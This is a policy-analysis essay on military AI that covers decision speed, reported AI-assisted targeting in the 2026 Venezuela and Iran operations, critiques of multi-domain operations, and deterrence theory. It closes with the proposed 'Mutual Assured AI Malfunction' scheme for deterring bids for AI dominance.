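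That result assumes that the defender has to keep making new decisions. A missile crew with standing orders to fire on any warship entering a strait does not have to, and a force that has hidden its launchers and spread out its supplies may be able to wait. Annett and Giordano add that the advantage comes less from better sensors or faster weapons than from controlling what commanders see and which options they receive. If so, a side that decides faster using data the enemy has corrupted would only make its mistakes sooner.

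### From an edge to lasting dominance

Some advocates expect AI to provide much more than an edge in battle. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* predicts that the first country to make full use of AI agents in military decisions will shape the rest of the century. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the company's call for the United States to exploit its "first-mover advantage" before its adversaries do. Scale AI would profit if the Pentagon took this advice, though that does not make its argument wrong.

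The argument is that a lead in very capable AI compounds. Better AI helps engineers design weapons, write software and run simulations, and those advances help them build the next generation sooner. Developers can also use data from combat to improve the systems further. Hegseth's strategy relies on a modest form of this argument when it calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

A lead compounds only if it raises the leader's rate of improvement. Suppose one side's AI is twice as useful as the other's. If both improve by 5% a month, it will still be twice as useful after two years. If the lead lets the first side improve by 10% a month while the other stays at 5%, it will be about six times as useful by then. The stronger version of the argument therefore depends on the leader being able to turn its AI into faster progress, and on rivals being unable to copy the results quickly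 enough to keep up.

Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, make a version of this argument in the PLA's official newspaper. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI on a par with human intelligence, would speed up science as well as improve existing weapons. They suggest that the weaker side in a very unequal contest might have no chance to act. In a similar American scenario, published online in Small Wars Journal, AGI systems attack the full range of an enemy's systems in the first seconds of a war.

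Rong and Hu are far from sure of this. They expect AGI to prevent many miscalculations but to create new uncertainty, because people have little experience with it and cannot easily see how it works. They also point to a dilemma, since AGI loses much of its deterrent effect if people keep the authority to fire, but handing over that authority lets machines decide who lives and dies. American advocates face the same problem, because a war that unfolds in seconds leaves no time for the human decisions that US officials have promised to preserve.

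### American warnings about China's kill webs

At the Reagan National Defense Forum in early December 2026, Senator Mike Rounds said that China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American system for managing strikes across the services. Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said China had added AI over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Horacio Rozanski, who runs the defence contractor Booz Allen, said at the same event that advanced Nvidia chips would suit AI for such networks.

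Trevithick notes that China's longest-range missiles depend on such a network because an aircraft carrier keeps moving after the missile is launched. Satellite images show a full-size model of an American carrier on a test range in the Chinese desert, which makes clear what China wants to hit. Tracking a real carrier at sea is much harder.

Rounds's committees receive classified intelligence, so his warning should be taken seriously. But he gave no figures and described no test, so the public cannot tell how well the network works or how it would perform under jamming. His account also makes lasting American dominance seem less likely. If China can close the gap this fast, both sides may soon have quick kill chains, and speed alone would give neither much of an advantage.

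### AI in Venezuela and Iran

American forces used Claude during the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to two sources quoted in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had reached the model through Palantir, the company behind the Maven software. Reuters could not immediately verify that report (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), the Wall Street Journal also reported that AI helped with targeting for the bombing of sites in Caracas. Anthropic declined to comment on any specific operation.

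None of these accounts shows how much time AI saved or whether the raid would have failed without it. The United States also chose when to strike a much weaker opponent, so its staffs needed speed less than they would against China.

The war with Iran offers more evidence. The United States and Israel began their strikes on February 28, 2026, and American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total was more than 5,500 by March 11 and had passed 13,000 by April 9. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites these counts from US Central Command.

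Central Command has publicly described part of what AI did. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported that AI tools screened incoming data first so that analysts could concentrate on what mattered. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said that the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. DefenseScoop also quoted him as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

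The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises two newspaper reports that made stronger claims than Cooper did. The Washington Post wrote that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian wrote that it also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past results, and helped assess whether a strike was legal.

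Claude's part was probably smaller than some headlines implied. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) points out that Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before it had a language model. Claude seems to help users work with Maven's other tools rather than recommend targets itself. Maven is also only part of targeting. Intelligence staff list possible targets and places forces must not hit, specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander before planners turn the target list into orders. AI can shorten several of these stages, but Pentagon policy requires people to select every target.

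The first day's total is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it appears. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, but Cooper described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the American assault on Iraq in 2003, long before Maven existed. The two comparisons cannot both measure growth in the number of targets hit. Staffs can also spend years preparing the target list for the first day of a war. Between the first day and April 9, the average was about 300 targets a day, which may be a better guide to the pace American forces could sustain. That average depended on aircraft, missiles and Iran's weakened defences as well as software, and nobody has published an estimate of what it would have been without AI.

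Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well people checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and they may have reviewed most of these before the war. During the campaign, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of the military base next door but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

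Defense One concludes that targeting moved faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but the error had been in the data for about ten years, so a slower staff might have missed it too. Either way, the case slightly weakens the first step of the argument, because combining data faster does not correct outdated data.

Defense One also cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who sees "operational excellence" in such targeting but no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war. The decision-speed argument depends on that link. An American victory over Iran would be weak evidence for it, because the United States had far stronger air forces to begin with. The strongest evidence against the argument would be a slower opponent that is hit by thousands of fast, accurate strikes, still makes its decisions in time, and keeps the faster side from achieving its war aims.

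## The case that organisations and networks limit AI

Sceptics mostly accept that AI makes military staffs faster, but they doubt that armed forces can turn that speed into victory. Some think the concept of multi-domain operations (MDO) is too vague to guide the forces that AI would link. Others argue that AI speeds up data handling but leaves people with more hard decisions than before.

### A year of interviews about MDO

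In *Breaking Patterns*, Ellison and Sweijs (2023) compared the NATO, British, Danish, French, German, Israeli, Taiwanese and US versions of multi-domain operations (MDO) to find out whether MDO would help win wars. Both work at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and did the research under an agreement with the Dutch army. They read official documents, visited planners and researchers in four countries, and interviewed Danish and French experts remotely. For Taiwan, they relied on documents and earlier research.

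The countries studied did not mean the same thing by "multi-domain". *Empty Promises?*, a shorter account of the research in War on the Rocks, notes that Britain follows the word with "integration", Israel with "manoeuvre" and Taiwan with "deterrence". Most of the countries count only the five military domains, while Britain and Taiwan may include other parts of government. German and Hebrew speakers sometimes use "domain" and "dimension" interchangeably. Two allies could therefore agree on a multi-domain plan and expect different things from it.

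Rivalry between services further hindered multi-domain operations (MDO), above all in the United States, where the Army and Air Force developed competing versions of the concept and each service trains, budgets and buys equipment through its own channels. In Britain, the resistance came from the Foreign Office and Parliament, because the concept seemed to put the military in charge of coordinating other ministries. In Israel, the airborne and armoured corps disagree about which of them is responsible for MDO.

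Ellison and Sweijs thought that the sensors and long-range missiles behind multi-domain operations were fairly mature, but that the communications were not. Nearly every version of the concept assumed that forces would stay connected in combat, although Russia, China and Iran have spent decades learning to jam their opponents' signals. The US Army planned for lost communications by relying on mission command, which lets units act on their commander's aim without waiting for further orders. But a missile crew that was cut off would still need someone else's data to hit a distant ship.

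The concepts also described threats vaguely. Britain, France, Germany and Denmark clearly had Russia in mind, but their published concepts did not explain how Russian forces fight or which Russian methods MDO should defeat. Ellison and Sweijs acknowledge that secrecy may account for some of the vagueness.

### The missing defeat mechanism

A defeat mechanism is the process by which physical or psychological damage makes an enemy lose. Ellison and Sweijs use three, in which an army destroys the enemy's forces, circumvents them by acting where or how they cannot respond, or disintegrates them by breaking the links that let units work together.

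Ellison and Sweijs suggest that planners write the mechanism as an "if, then, because" sentence. In their example, if NATO combines long-range missiles with strong forward defences, then it can defeat a Russian attack in the east, because the missiles hit the units behind the front while the defences stop the assault. The "because" part makes the claim testable. An exercise before a war could show whether the missiles hit the rear units in time and whether the front holds while they do. If Russian reserves reached the front anyway, the planners would know which part of their reasoning had failed. Ellison and Sweijs think the evidence from Ukraine suggests this particular plan would not work.

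Only France, Israel and Taiwan came close to such an argument. France wants to stop an opponent's units from coordinating. Israel and Taiwan plan to destroy an attacker's forces very early, since neither has much territory to give up while it prepares. Ellison and Sweijs found at most an implicit argument in the other five versions, including the American one. That is slightly unfair to the US Army, whose concept has a stage devoted to "dis-integrating" enemy air defences. It is less clear from the concept why Russia or China would accept defeat once those defences had broken down.

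Ellison and Sweijs judged China's concept "quite robust" by comparison. It is directed at a specific enemy, the United States, and sets out a way to win by finding and striking weak points in the American system. It also uses weapons China already has, and relations among the services and with political leaders seem clearer. But China was not one of the eight cases, and they introduce its concept through the Pentagon's summary. A year of frank conversations with Western officers will reveal faults that no one could find in a summary of Chinese doctrine.

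Many of the same criticisms appear in *Multidomain Operations*, a 2026 book edited by the military analysts Amos Fox and Franz-Stefan Gady, which includes a chapter by Ellison and Sweijs. Its harshest line is that MDO is "all façade and no filler". According to Wavell Room's review of the book, contributors argue that the Army wrote the doctrine to satisfy many offices and never explained how combining domains leads to victory. One contributor, Robert Rose, describes combat teams that could not apply the doctrine because they struggled to understand it. Another, Heather Venable, blames rivalry between the services, with the Army trying to catch up.

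The Army developed MDO to solve a definite problem, which was that Russian and Chinese missiles could keep its forces away. This origin does not fit the book's thesis, which HCSS, Ellison and Sweijs's institute, summarises as MDO being "a solution in search of a problem". The contributors are more convincing when they say that the Army designed MDO for one enemy in Europe and then applied it everywhere.

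Michael Kofman and Gady add in their chapter that manoeuvre, which is central to MDO, has not lived up to its reputation in Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2026) finds it ironic that a doctrine designed against Russia has not brought Ukraine victory. But Ukraine has fought without the air power and the number of long-range missiles that American planners assume, so its war does not fairly test the whole doctrine.

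The book's criticism of MDO is stronger than its case for a replacement. Fox and Gady hint that ordinary joint operations, in which the services work together under one commander, might be enough. Frank Hoffman, who wrote the foreword, agrees that MDO has no clear theory of victory but considers it a necessary step.

### Cheaper prediction and more valuable judgment

Even a clear doctrine would not settle what AI can do in a headquarters. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as working out that a blur in a satellite image is a destroyer. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether sinking the destroyer is worth the risk to a nearby ferry.

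In the journal article *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes good data and human judgment more valuable. As AI makes prediction easier, people use more of it and need more of the data and judgment that go with it. The article adds that militaries may have neither in wartime.

American targeting shows how faster software can shift the pressure onto human reviewers. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes an official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets staffs could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If each target needs 15 minutes of human review, 100 targets take 25 hours, slightly more than one desk staffed around the clock can manage in a day. Reviewing 5,000 takes 1,250 hours, or about 52 such desks. With only one desk,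 reviewers would have about 17 seconds for each target.

Reviews may already have been that short elsewhere. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a +972 Magazine report that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person an AI system had flagged in Gaza. Israel's military disputes parts of that report. A former senior American officer told Defense One (2026) that demand for new targets grows after about two weeks of any war, when forces have worked through their prepared list.

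Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI's usefulness to depend on the data available and on how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | AI can often work alone, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and AI work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

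AI lets commanders centralise decisions when they can make the necessary judgments in advance. For example, a supply officer can set one rule for reordering fuel, and software can apply it thousands of times. In a crowded city, no rule covers every case, so more decisions fall to junior soldiers, who must also notice when the software is wrong.

An enemy will try to make data worse and judgment harder, and could do so by planting false data, hiding among civilians, or spreading disinformation that divides allies. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make wars longer and less decisive, the opposite of what advocates of decision speed expect. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI depends on stable institutions that war often lacks. For example, an online shop soon learns whether a customer bought what its software recommended, but an army may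 never learn whether it bombed the right building.

Recent gains in AI weaken some of this case. In 2020 the robotics researcher Missy Cummings wrote in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* that very few military systems in use relied on AI and that AI coped badly with uncertainty. The first claim is now false and the second is much less true. Models draft plans and combine reports in many formats, so AI can do far more of the intelligence and planning work than Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. A model trained on enough of a commander's decisions may also predict the next one, which turns some judgment into prediction. Better models could also help with bad data, for example by detecting that a building in an old target file has become a school.

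Choosing between competing aims has proved harder to delegate to AI. Planners at US Forces Japan used Claude and other models to help define the purpose of their headquarters, which prepares forces, manages the alliance, carries out policy and conducts diplomacy. Denzel (2026), who took part, reports in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* that each draft was tidy and plausible but favoured one role and distorted the others. The planners eventually advised the commander to accept three separate roles. Denzel thinks easily produced drafts helped them see where the commander had to choose, but also tempted them to brief a neat plan before anyone had chosen. This is one planner's account, but it supports extending Goldfarb and Lindsay's main point to modern language models.

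Militaries still need to measure models' errors as the models improve. In tests by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024, and Maven has probably improved since. Kane and Chaudhry could find no newer public figures, even though American forces have since used Maven to help choose thousands of targets in Iran.

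### The capacity to adopt

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that how fast a military adopts a technology depends on money and on how much it has to reorganise. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. A cheap weapon that disrupts careers and command arrangements may spread more slowly among rich countries than an expensive one that fits existing units. In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he worries that American companies will lead the world in AI breakthroughs while their government lags in using them. He thinks China might get the technology later but adopt it faster.

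Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives an example from before the current AI boom. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The brigade's commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later tried to make such teams permanent, but chose the ageing Shadow drone because it was familiar. The Shadow took too long to launch, could not fly in some weather that Apaches could, and gave busy helicopter crews extra work. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it honoured Steckler's squadron, partly for persisting with the Shadow.

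The Pentagon's Replicator programme had the opposite problem, because its goals were ambitious but its procedures were old. In 2023 it set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades costing about $100,000 each, while many of Ukraine's drones cost less than $1,000. Officials involved told Steckler that the programme had no budget of its own and had to use the services' existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition.

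Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon also missed its own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its main new AI projects. It has cut the staff of its weapons-testing office too, by about half according to Kane and Chaudhry and by nearly three-quarters according to Steckler. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise sees the American problem as institutional rather than technological.

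Better models do little to weaken Horowitz's argument. If models improve every few months and the military adopts new ones only every few years, each new model widens the gap between what a country has invented and what its forces can use.

Urgency can close that gap. Before the 2022 invasion, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. An American company took its LUCAS attack drone from a $30 million contract to combat in less than a year. Steckler expects a war with China to remove most of the barriers he describes, but perhaps too late, because factories, doctrine and training would still take time to change.

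Reorganising too early is also dangerous. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) recalls that the US Army rebuilt its divisions in the 1950s around the small nuclear weapons it expected to use. The new units were too small for long battles, and the experiment took up nearly a decade. In the early 2000s the Army began redesigning its forces around automated vehicles that never matured, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Plummer wants the Pentagon to use AI where it already works, such as in logistics and intelligence analysis, and to put off redesigning its forces.

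### Electricity and the slow spread of AI

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, looks beyond the military to the whole economy. He warns against what he calls the innovation fallacy, the belief that the country that invents a technology will gain most from it. He argues that the advantage goes to countries that spread the technology widely, a process called diffusion. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) classifies AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only when people change the things around it.

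Their main example is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. By analogy, a headquarters that gives every officer a chatbot but keeps its old sections and approvals may gain much less than one that reorganises its work. Following Plummer's advice would therefore mean missing large gains if AI proves as useful as electricity.

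Electricity changed armed forces through many small inventions, including radio, searchlights, submarine engines and systems for aiming guns. It also let factories make more weapons. These changes took decades and favoured countries with strong electrical industries. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it had too few engineers and factories to match Britain across the full range of electrical technology. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe compare this with Russia's record on submarines, a narrower technology, to check that its trouble was with electricity in particular.

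If they are right, a lead in frontier models does not ensure an advantage on the battlefield, but weaker powers will also find it hard to overtake richer ones. Russia has the most reason to worry. The theory is harder to apply to the United States and China because they are strong in different industries. American companies lead in advanced models, while Steckler reports that Chinese companies make over 80% of the world's commercial drones.

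The electricity comparison probably exaggerates how long AI will take to spread. Electrification required wires and new factory layouts, while a model can reach millions of existing computers as soon as its developer releases it. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from allowing one company to supply frontier models to its most secret networks to allowing eight. Office work and intelligence analysis could therefore change within a few years. Drones and vehicles will take longer because someone has to build, fuel and repair them.

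### What the Army changed after watching Ukraine

The US Army had begun buying equipment for its multi-domain operations doctrine before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so its purchases offer a test of the doctrine. In Calcagno's collection, Bryan Clark describes how the Army revised its plans after 2022.

| Programme | Purpose | What the Army did | Lesson from Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
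| FARA scout helicopter | Scout in defended airspace | Cancelled it in 2024, after spending nearly $2 billion | Helicopters are easy to shoot down, and small drones can scout instead |
| M10 Booker light tank | Give advancing infantry protected firepower | Cancelled it in 2025 | A $500 drone can disable a tank |
| V-280 assault aircraft | Carry troops over long distances | Kept it but changed the tactics | Missiles and jamming must first suppress air defences |
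| Electronic warfare equipment | Jam and locate enemy signals | Moved it from vehicles to sets soldiers can carry | The Army copied what worked in Ukraine |

The Army also dropped its plan for a purpose-built robotic combat vehicle in favour of cheaper commercial ones. Besides the war in Ukraine, cost may have influenced these decisions.

The changes support Kofman and Gady's doubts about manoeuvre. Most of the abandoned equipment would have carried soldiers forward or scouted for them after missiles had opened the way. But the Army still wants to move fast, and hopes to use the V-280 to land several thousand soldiers up to 500 miles away in a single night.

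The Army dropped vehicles but kept its missiles and networks. The Precision Strike Missile, already in limited production, flies about 50 nautical miles farther than its predecessor, and a launcher can carry two instead of one. The Army's priorities are now communications, long-range fire from rockets or drones, and defence against enemy drones. These choices have made it more dependent on the connections that Ellison and Sweijs trust least.

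The record also counts against the more pessimistic claims about organisations. The Army cancelled FARA within about two years of the invasion, much faster than it gave up on the Shadow. However, stopping a programme is easier than learning to use a new system.

### The proponents' reply

Supporters of MDO answer that the Army now learns by experiment. Under Transformation in Contact, an initiative that began in 2024, units receive new drones, sensors and radios just before or during exercises at the main training centres. The soldiers decide whether the equipment is useful and work out tactics for it. Ellison and Sweijs similarly urged armies to move MDO from staff offices to training centres. These exercises can test whether a brigade stays connected under jamming, but they cannot easily show why a larger enemy would give up, which leaves the question of a defeat mechanism open.

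Proponents also point to JADC2's narrower aims, which the Army pursues through Project Convergence and the Navy through Project Overmatch. A smaller network is easier to build and test, but it has fewer backup routes for data if an enemy jams or destroys part of it.

Finally, proponents can argue that software integration is getting cheaper. Much of the work is writing programs that translate one system's data into another's format, which AI models that write code can speed up. This could weaken one of the sceptics' oldest objections, that joining decades of incompatible equipment costs too much. But systems must also be certified as secure enough for a government network, which Kane and Chaudhry report can take 12 to 18 months. If AI cut the programming from six months to one and approval still took 12, the total would fall only from 18 months to 13. Congress has written continuous approval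 into law, but no Pentagon decision-maker surveyed in mid-2026 reported getting approval in under six months.

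## Two views on whether the rivalry makes war likelier

Slow adoption may keep an AI lead from deciding wars, but it will not reassure a government that expects to fall behind, and leaders can go to war over a danger that never arrives. Pessimists describe several ways military AI could push leaders towards war. Optimists think nuclear weapons, better information and well-chosen threats will hold them back.

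### Less time to decide

The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in many smaller wars, and none grew into a direct war between them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this partly to conditions that AI could weaken: leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly, and understood which actions might bring a nuclear response.

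The pressure to fire early comes mainly from the opponent's speed. Suppose a government needs three hours to check a report of an attack, consult its generals and call the other side. If its opponent can find and destroy its missile launchers within 40 minutes, the government could lose the launchers before it finishes checking. Its leaders might then fire because of a false report, even if they had given no machine the authority to fire.

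Speed can also make it harder to back down. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that a threat works only if the target believes giving in will spare it. A government has less reason to give in if the punishment comes too fast for anyone to stop, or if AI agents control it and nobody knows whether their orders can be reversed.

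But AI could also give leaders some time back. If software sorts warning data in five minutes instead of an hour, the government in the example gains 55 minutes. The net effect depends on whether AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up warning and diplomacy. Kempkey and colleagues think it is only "somewhat likely" that smaller wars will draw in great powers more often this way, and they do not estimate how much more often.

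### Shared satellites and networks

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, satellites or networks. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles heading for the United States and also help defend troops against shorter-range conventional ones. In a war over Taiwan, China might blind such a satellite to get its conventional missiles through. Washington could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

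AI-linked forces could make such mistakes more likely because they connect more users to the same systems. Some of the links that American and Chinese doctrine would target may also carry nuclear orders. *Cross-Domain Deterrence in the Age of AI and Cyber Weapons*, from the Pakistani research institute ISSI, gives the example of a single cyber attack that blinds satellites or cuts off communications that forces depend on. The attacker may only want to slow a conventional strike, but the defender cannot easily tell what else the attacker has reached.

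Governments could reduce this danger by giving nuclear forces their own satellites and communication links and telling rivals which ones they are. That would cost money and lose some of the efficiency of sharing. Rivals might also suspect that the "nuclear-only" satellites were helping conventional forces.

### Weapons that work only while they are secret

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The two sides may fail to find it if they disagree about who would win. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, point out that revealing a secret capability lets the enemy take countermeasures. A state with such a capability therefore cannot easily use it to persuade the other side to settle.

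Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, and each expects a war to do it damage worth 0.1. The first has secretly found a way to shut down the second's air defences, which raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. It expects 0.7 from a war (0.8 − 0.1), so it will not settle for less. The second still thinks the chances are even, so it expects 0.4 from a war and will concede no more than 0.6. The two therefore cannot agree. If both knew the true odds, they could settle on any division that gave the first between 0.7 and 0.9. But if the first reveals its advantage, the second can repair its defences and make the chances even again.

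AI makes this problem more common if it helps states find flaws in each other's software. It is also harder to show what a military model can do than to parade a missile because, as Lonergan notes, outsiders cannot easily inspect the model or the data behind it. Lindsay and Gartzke allow that a state can sometimes benefit from revealing a secret. Revealing one should work best when the other side cannot quickly fix the weakness it exposes.

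### Fear of a coming shift in power

Two governments can agree on their current chances of winning a war and still fight because they expect those chances to change. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why a rising state may be unable to prevent such a war by offering concessions to a declining one. Many of the concessions would have to come later, when the rising state would be strong enough to withhold them. The declining state may foresee this and attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

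In a simplified version of Powell's model, two states dispute territory that yields 1 each year. The winner of a war keeps all the territory, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 a year by fighting. One state is declining but now has an even chance of winning.

| | Chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | Chance falls from 0.5 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the declining state gets by fighting now | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
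| What the rising state could later get by fighting | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| The most that leaves for the declining state | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Better choice for the declining state | Fight | Wait |

The declining state gains by fighting now if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Those losses total 0.2 here, so it gains if it expects a fall of 0.3 but not if it expects a fall of 0.1. Powell instead measures the losses as the share of the territory that fighting destroys, but his formula gives the same result in both cases if war destroys a fifth of it.

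The same reasoning applies when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose each side would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 35% of the time if its opponent did. Letting the opponent attack first would then lower a side's chance of winning by 0.3. This is more than the combined losses from war, so no division of the territory would make both sides prefer peace to striking first.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker. It assumes that both states know the odds, the costs and the coming shift, that neither can make a binding promise, and that war settles the dispute for good. The states must also care about the future. If the larger fall is a year away, war is the better choice for a declining state that values next year at more than about 86% of this one, even if the rising state hands over all the territory until then. A slow shift is less dangerous than a sudden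 one because, if the same fall took three years, the declining state would have to value each year at more than about 95% of the one before.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not prevent the war by limiting its own future strength. States have created demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes for this reason. With AI, a state could limit the computing power it uses, but its rival would need a way to check that it had done so. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose chips that could prove how their owners had used them. If inspectors tested one chip in a thousand for tampering, and 1,000 chips had been altered, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. Rivals would first have to trust the chips' design and the factories that made them, which could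 be as hard as trusting each other.

Promises alone would be even less convincing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far stronger. Its leaders could also be replaced, or become more ambitious as dominance came within reach.

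However, rivals may doubt that AI can give any state such dominance, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it against them. Suppose a rival gives each of these three things an even chance, independent of the others. The chance that all three are true is then one in eight. Even if US dominance would cut the rival's chance of winning from one half to zero, its expected loss is only about 0.06 (0.5 ÷ 8), well below the combined cost of 0.2. This makes preventive war look unlikely, though leaders may not average the risks so calmly when they think their country's survival is at stake.

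Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that a war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another from gaining one. If they are right, the leading state may be more dangerous than those trying to catch up.

### Warning, winning and hiding

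Cross-domain deterrence means using threats or capabilities in one domain to discourage an attack in another. *Cross-domain deterrence* (2019), a book edited by Lindsay and Gartzke, traces the idea to near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, when American officials faced new threats to their military systems in space and cyberspace. A country that could not protect all its satellites might still deter an attack on them by threatening the attacker's ships or economy.

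Lindsay and Gartzke give optimists a reason to think such combinations can work, because forces in different domains suit different purposes. Some are best for making believable threats, others for winning battles, and others for gaining an advantage cheaply or secretly. Lindsay and Gartzke treat nuclear weapons as a separate domain because the weapons' political effects are so different.

| Domain | Making threats believable | Winning a war | Keeping costs and risks low |
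|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Strong | Depends | Weak |
| Sea | Depends | Strong | Depends |
| Air | Weak | Strong | Depends |
| Nuclear missiles | Strong | Depends | Weak |
| Space | Depends | Strong | Strong |
| Cyber | Weak | Depends | Strong |

Troops stationed abroad make good warnings because they are expensive to keep there, hard to hide and slow to leave. Ships can bring force to many more places, but Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) note that their mobility also leaves others unsure where they will be and for how long. Cyber weapons make poor warnings because they are cheap and easy to hide.

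NATO combined these strengths during the Cold War. American troops in West Germany might not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but their deaths would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Air power and the AirLand Battle doctrine later gave NATO a better chance of stopping the attack as well. Optimists can similarly expect AI to help forces fight better while troops on the ground show a country's commitment.

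However, Lindsay and Gartzke conclude in their later book *Elements of Deterrence* that "all good things do not go together" in deterrence. A government that brings troops home to pay for satellites and software may fight better, but its promises to fight may be less convincing.

The Biden administration took up a similar idea in its 2022 National Defense Strategy. Its "integrated deterrence" combined military forces in every domain with diplomacy, economic pressure and help from allies, so an attacker who defeated one kind of response would still face the others. Having so many options helps Washington, but it also makes it harder for Moscow to know which actions would start a war. If Russia jammed an American satellite, the United States could respond with anything from sanctions to a missile strike.

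### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to prevent an AI war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to dominate everyone else. Each would threaten to sabotage its rivals' projects before they succeeded, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

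The threats would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project and might then secretly damage its training runs. If this failed, it could openly launch cyber attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that show which projects are harmless.

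Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly modeled on nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack it can hardly miss, whereas under MAIM a state has to sabotage its rival's AI project before the rival has the capability it fears. The state therefore needs to know how close the rival is, decide which step is too dangerous, and judge how the rival will respond.

#### Detection

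Satellite images show how large a data centre is, but they don't show what the models inside it can do. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a state's spies identify 90% of the dangerous projects but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. If the state attacked every project they flagged, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

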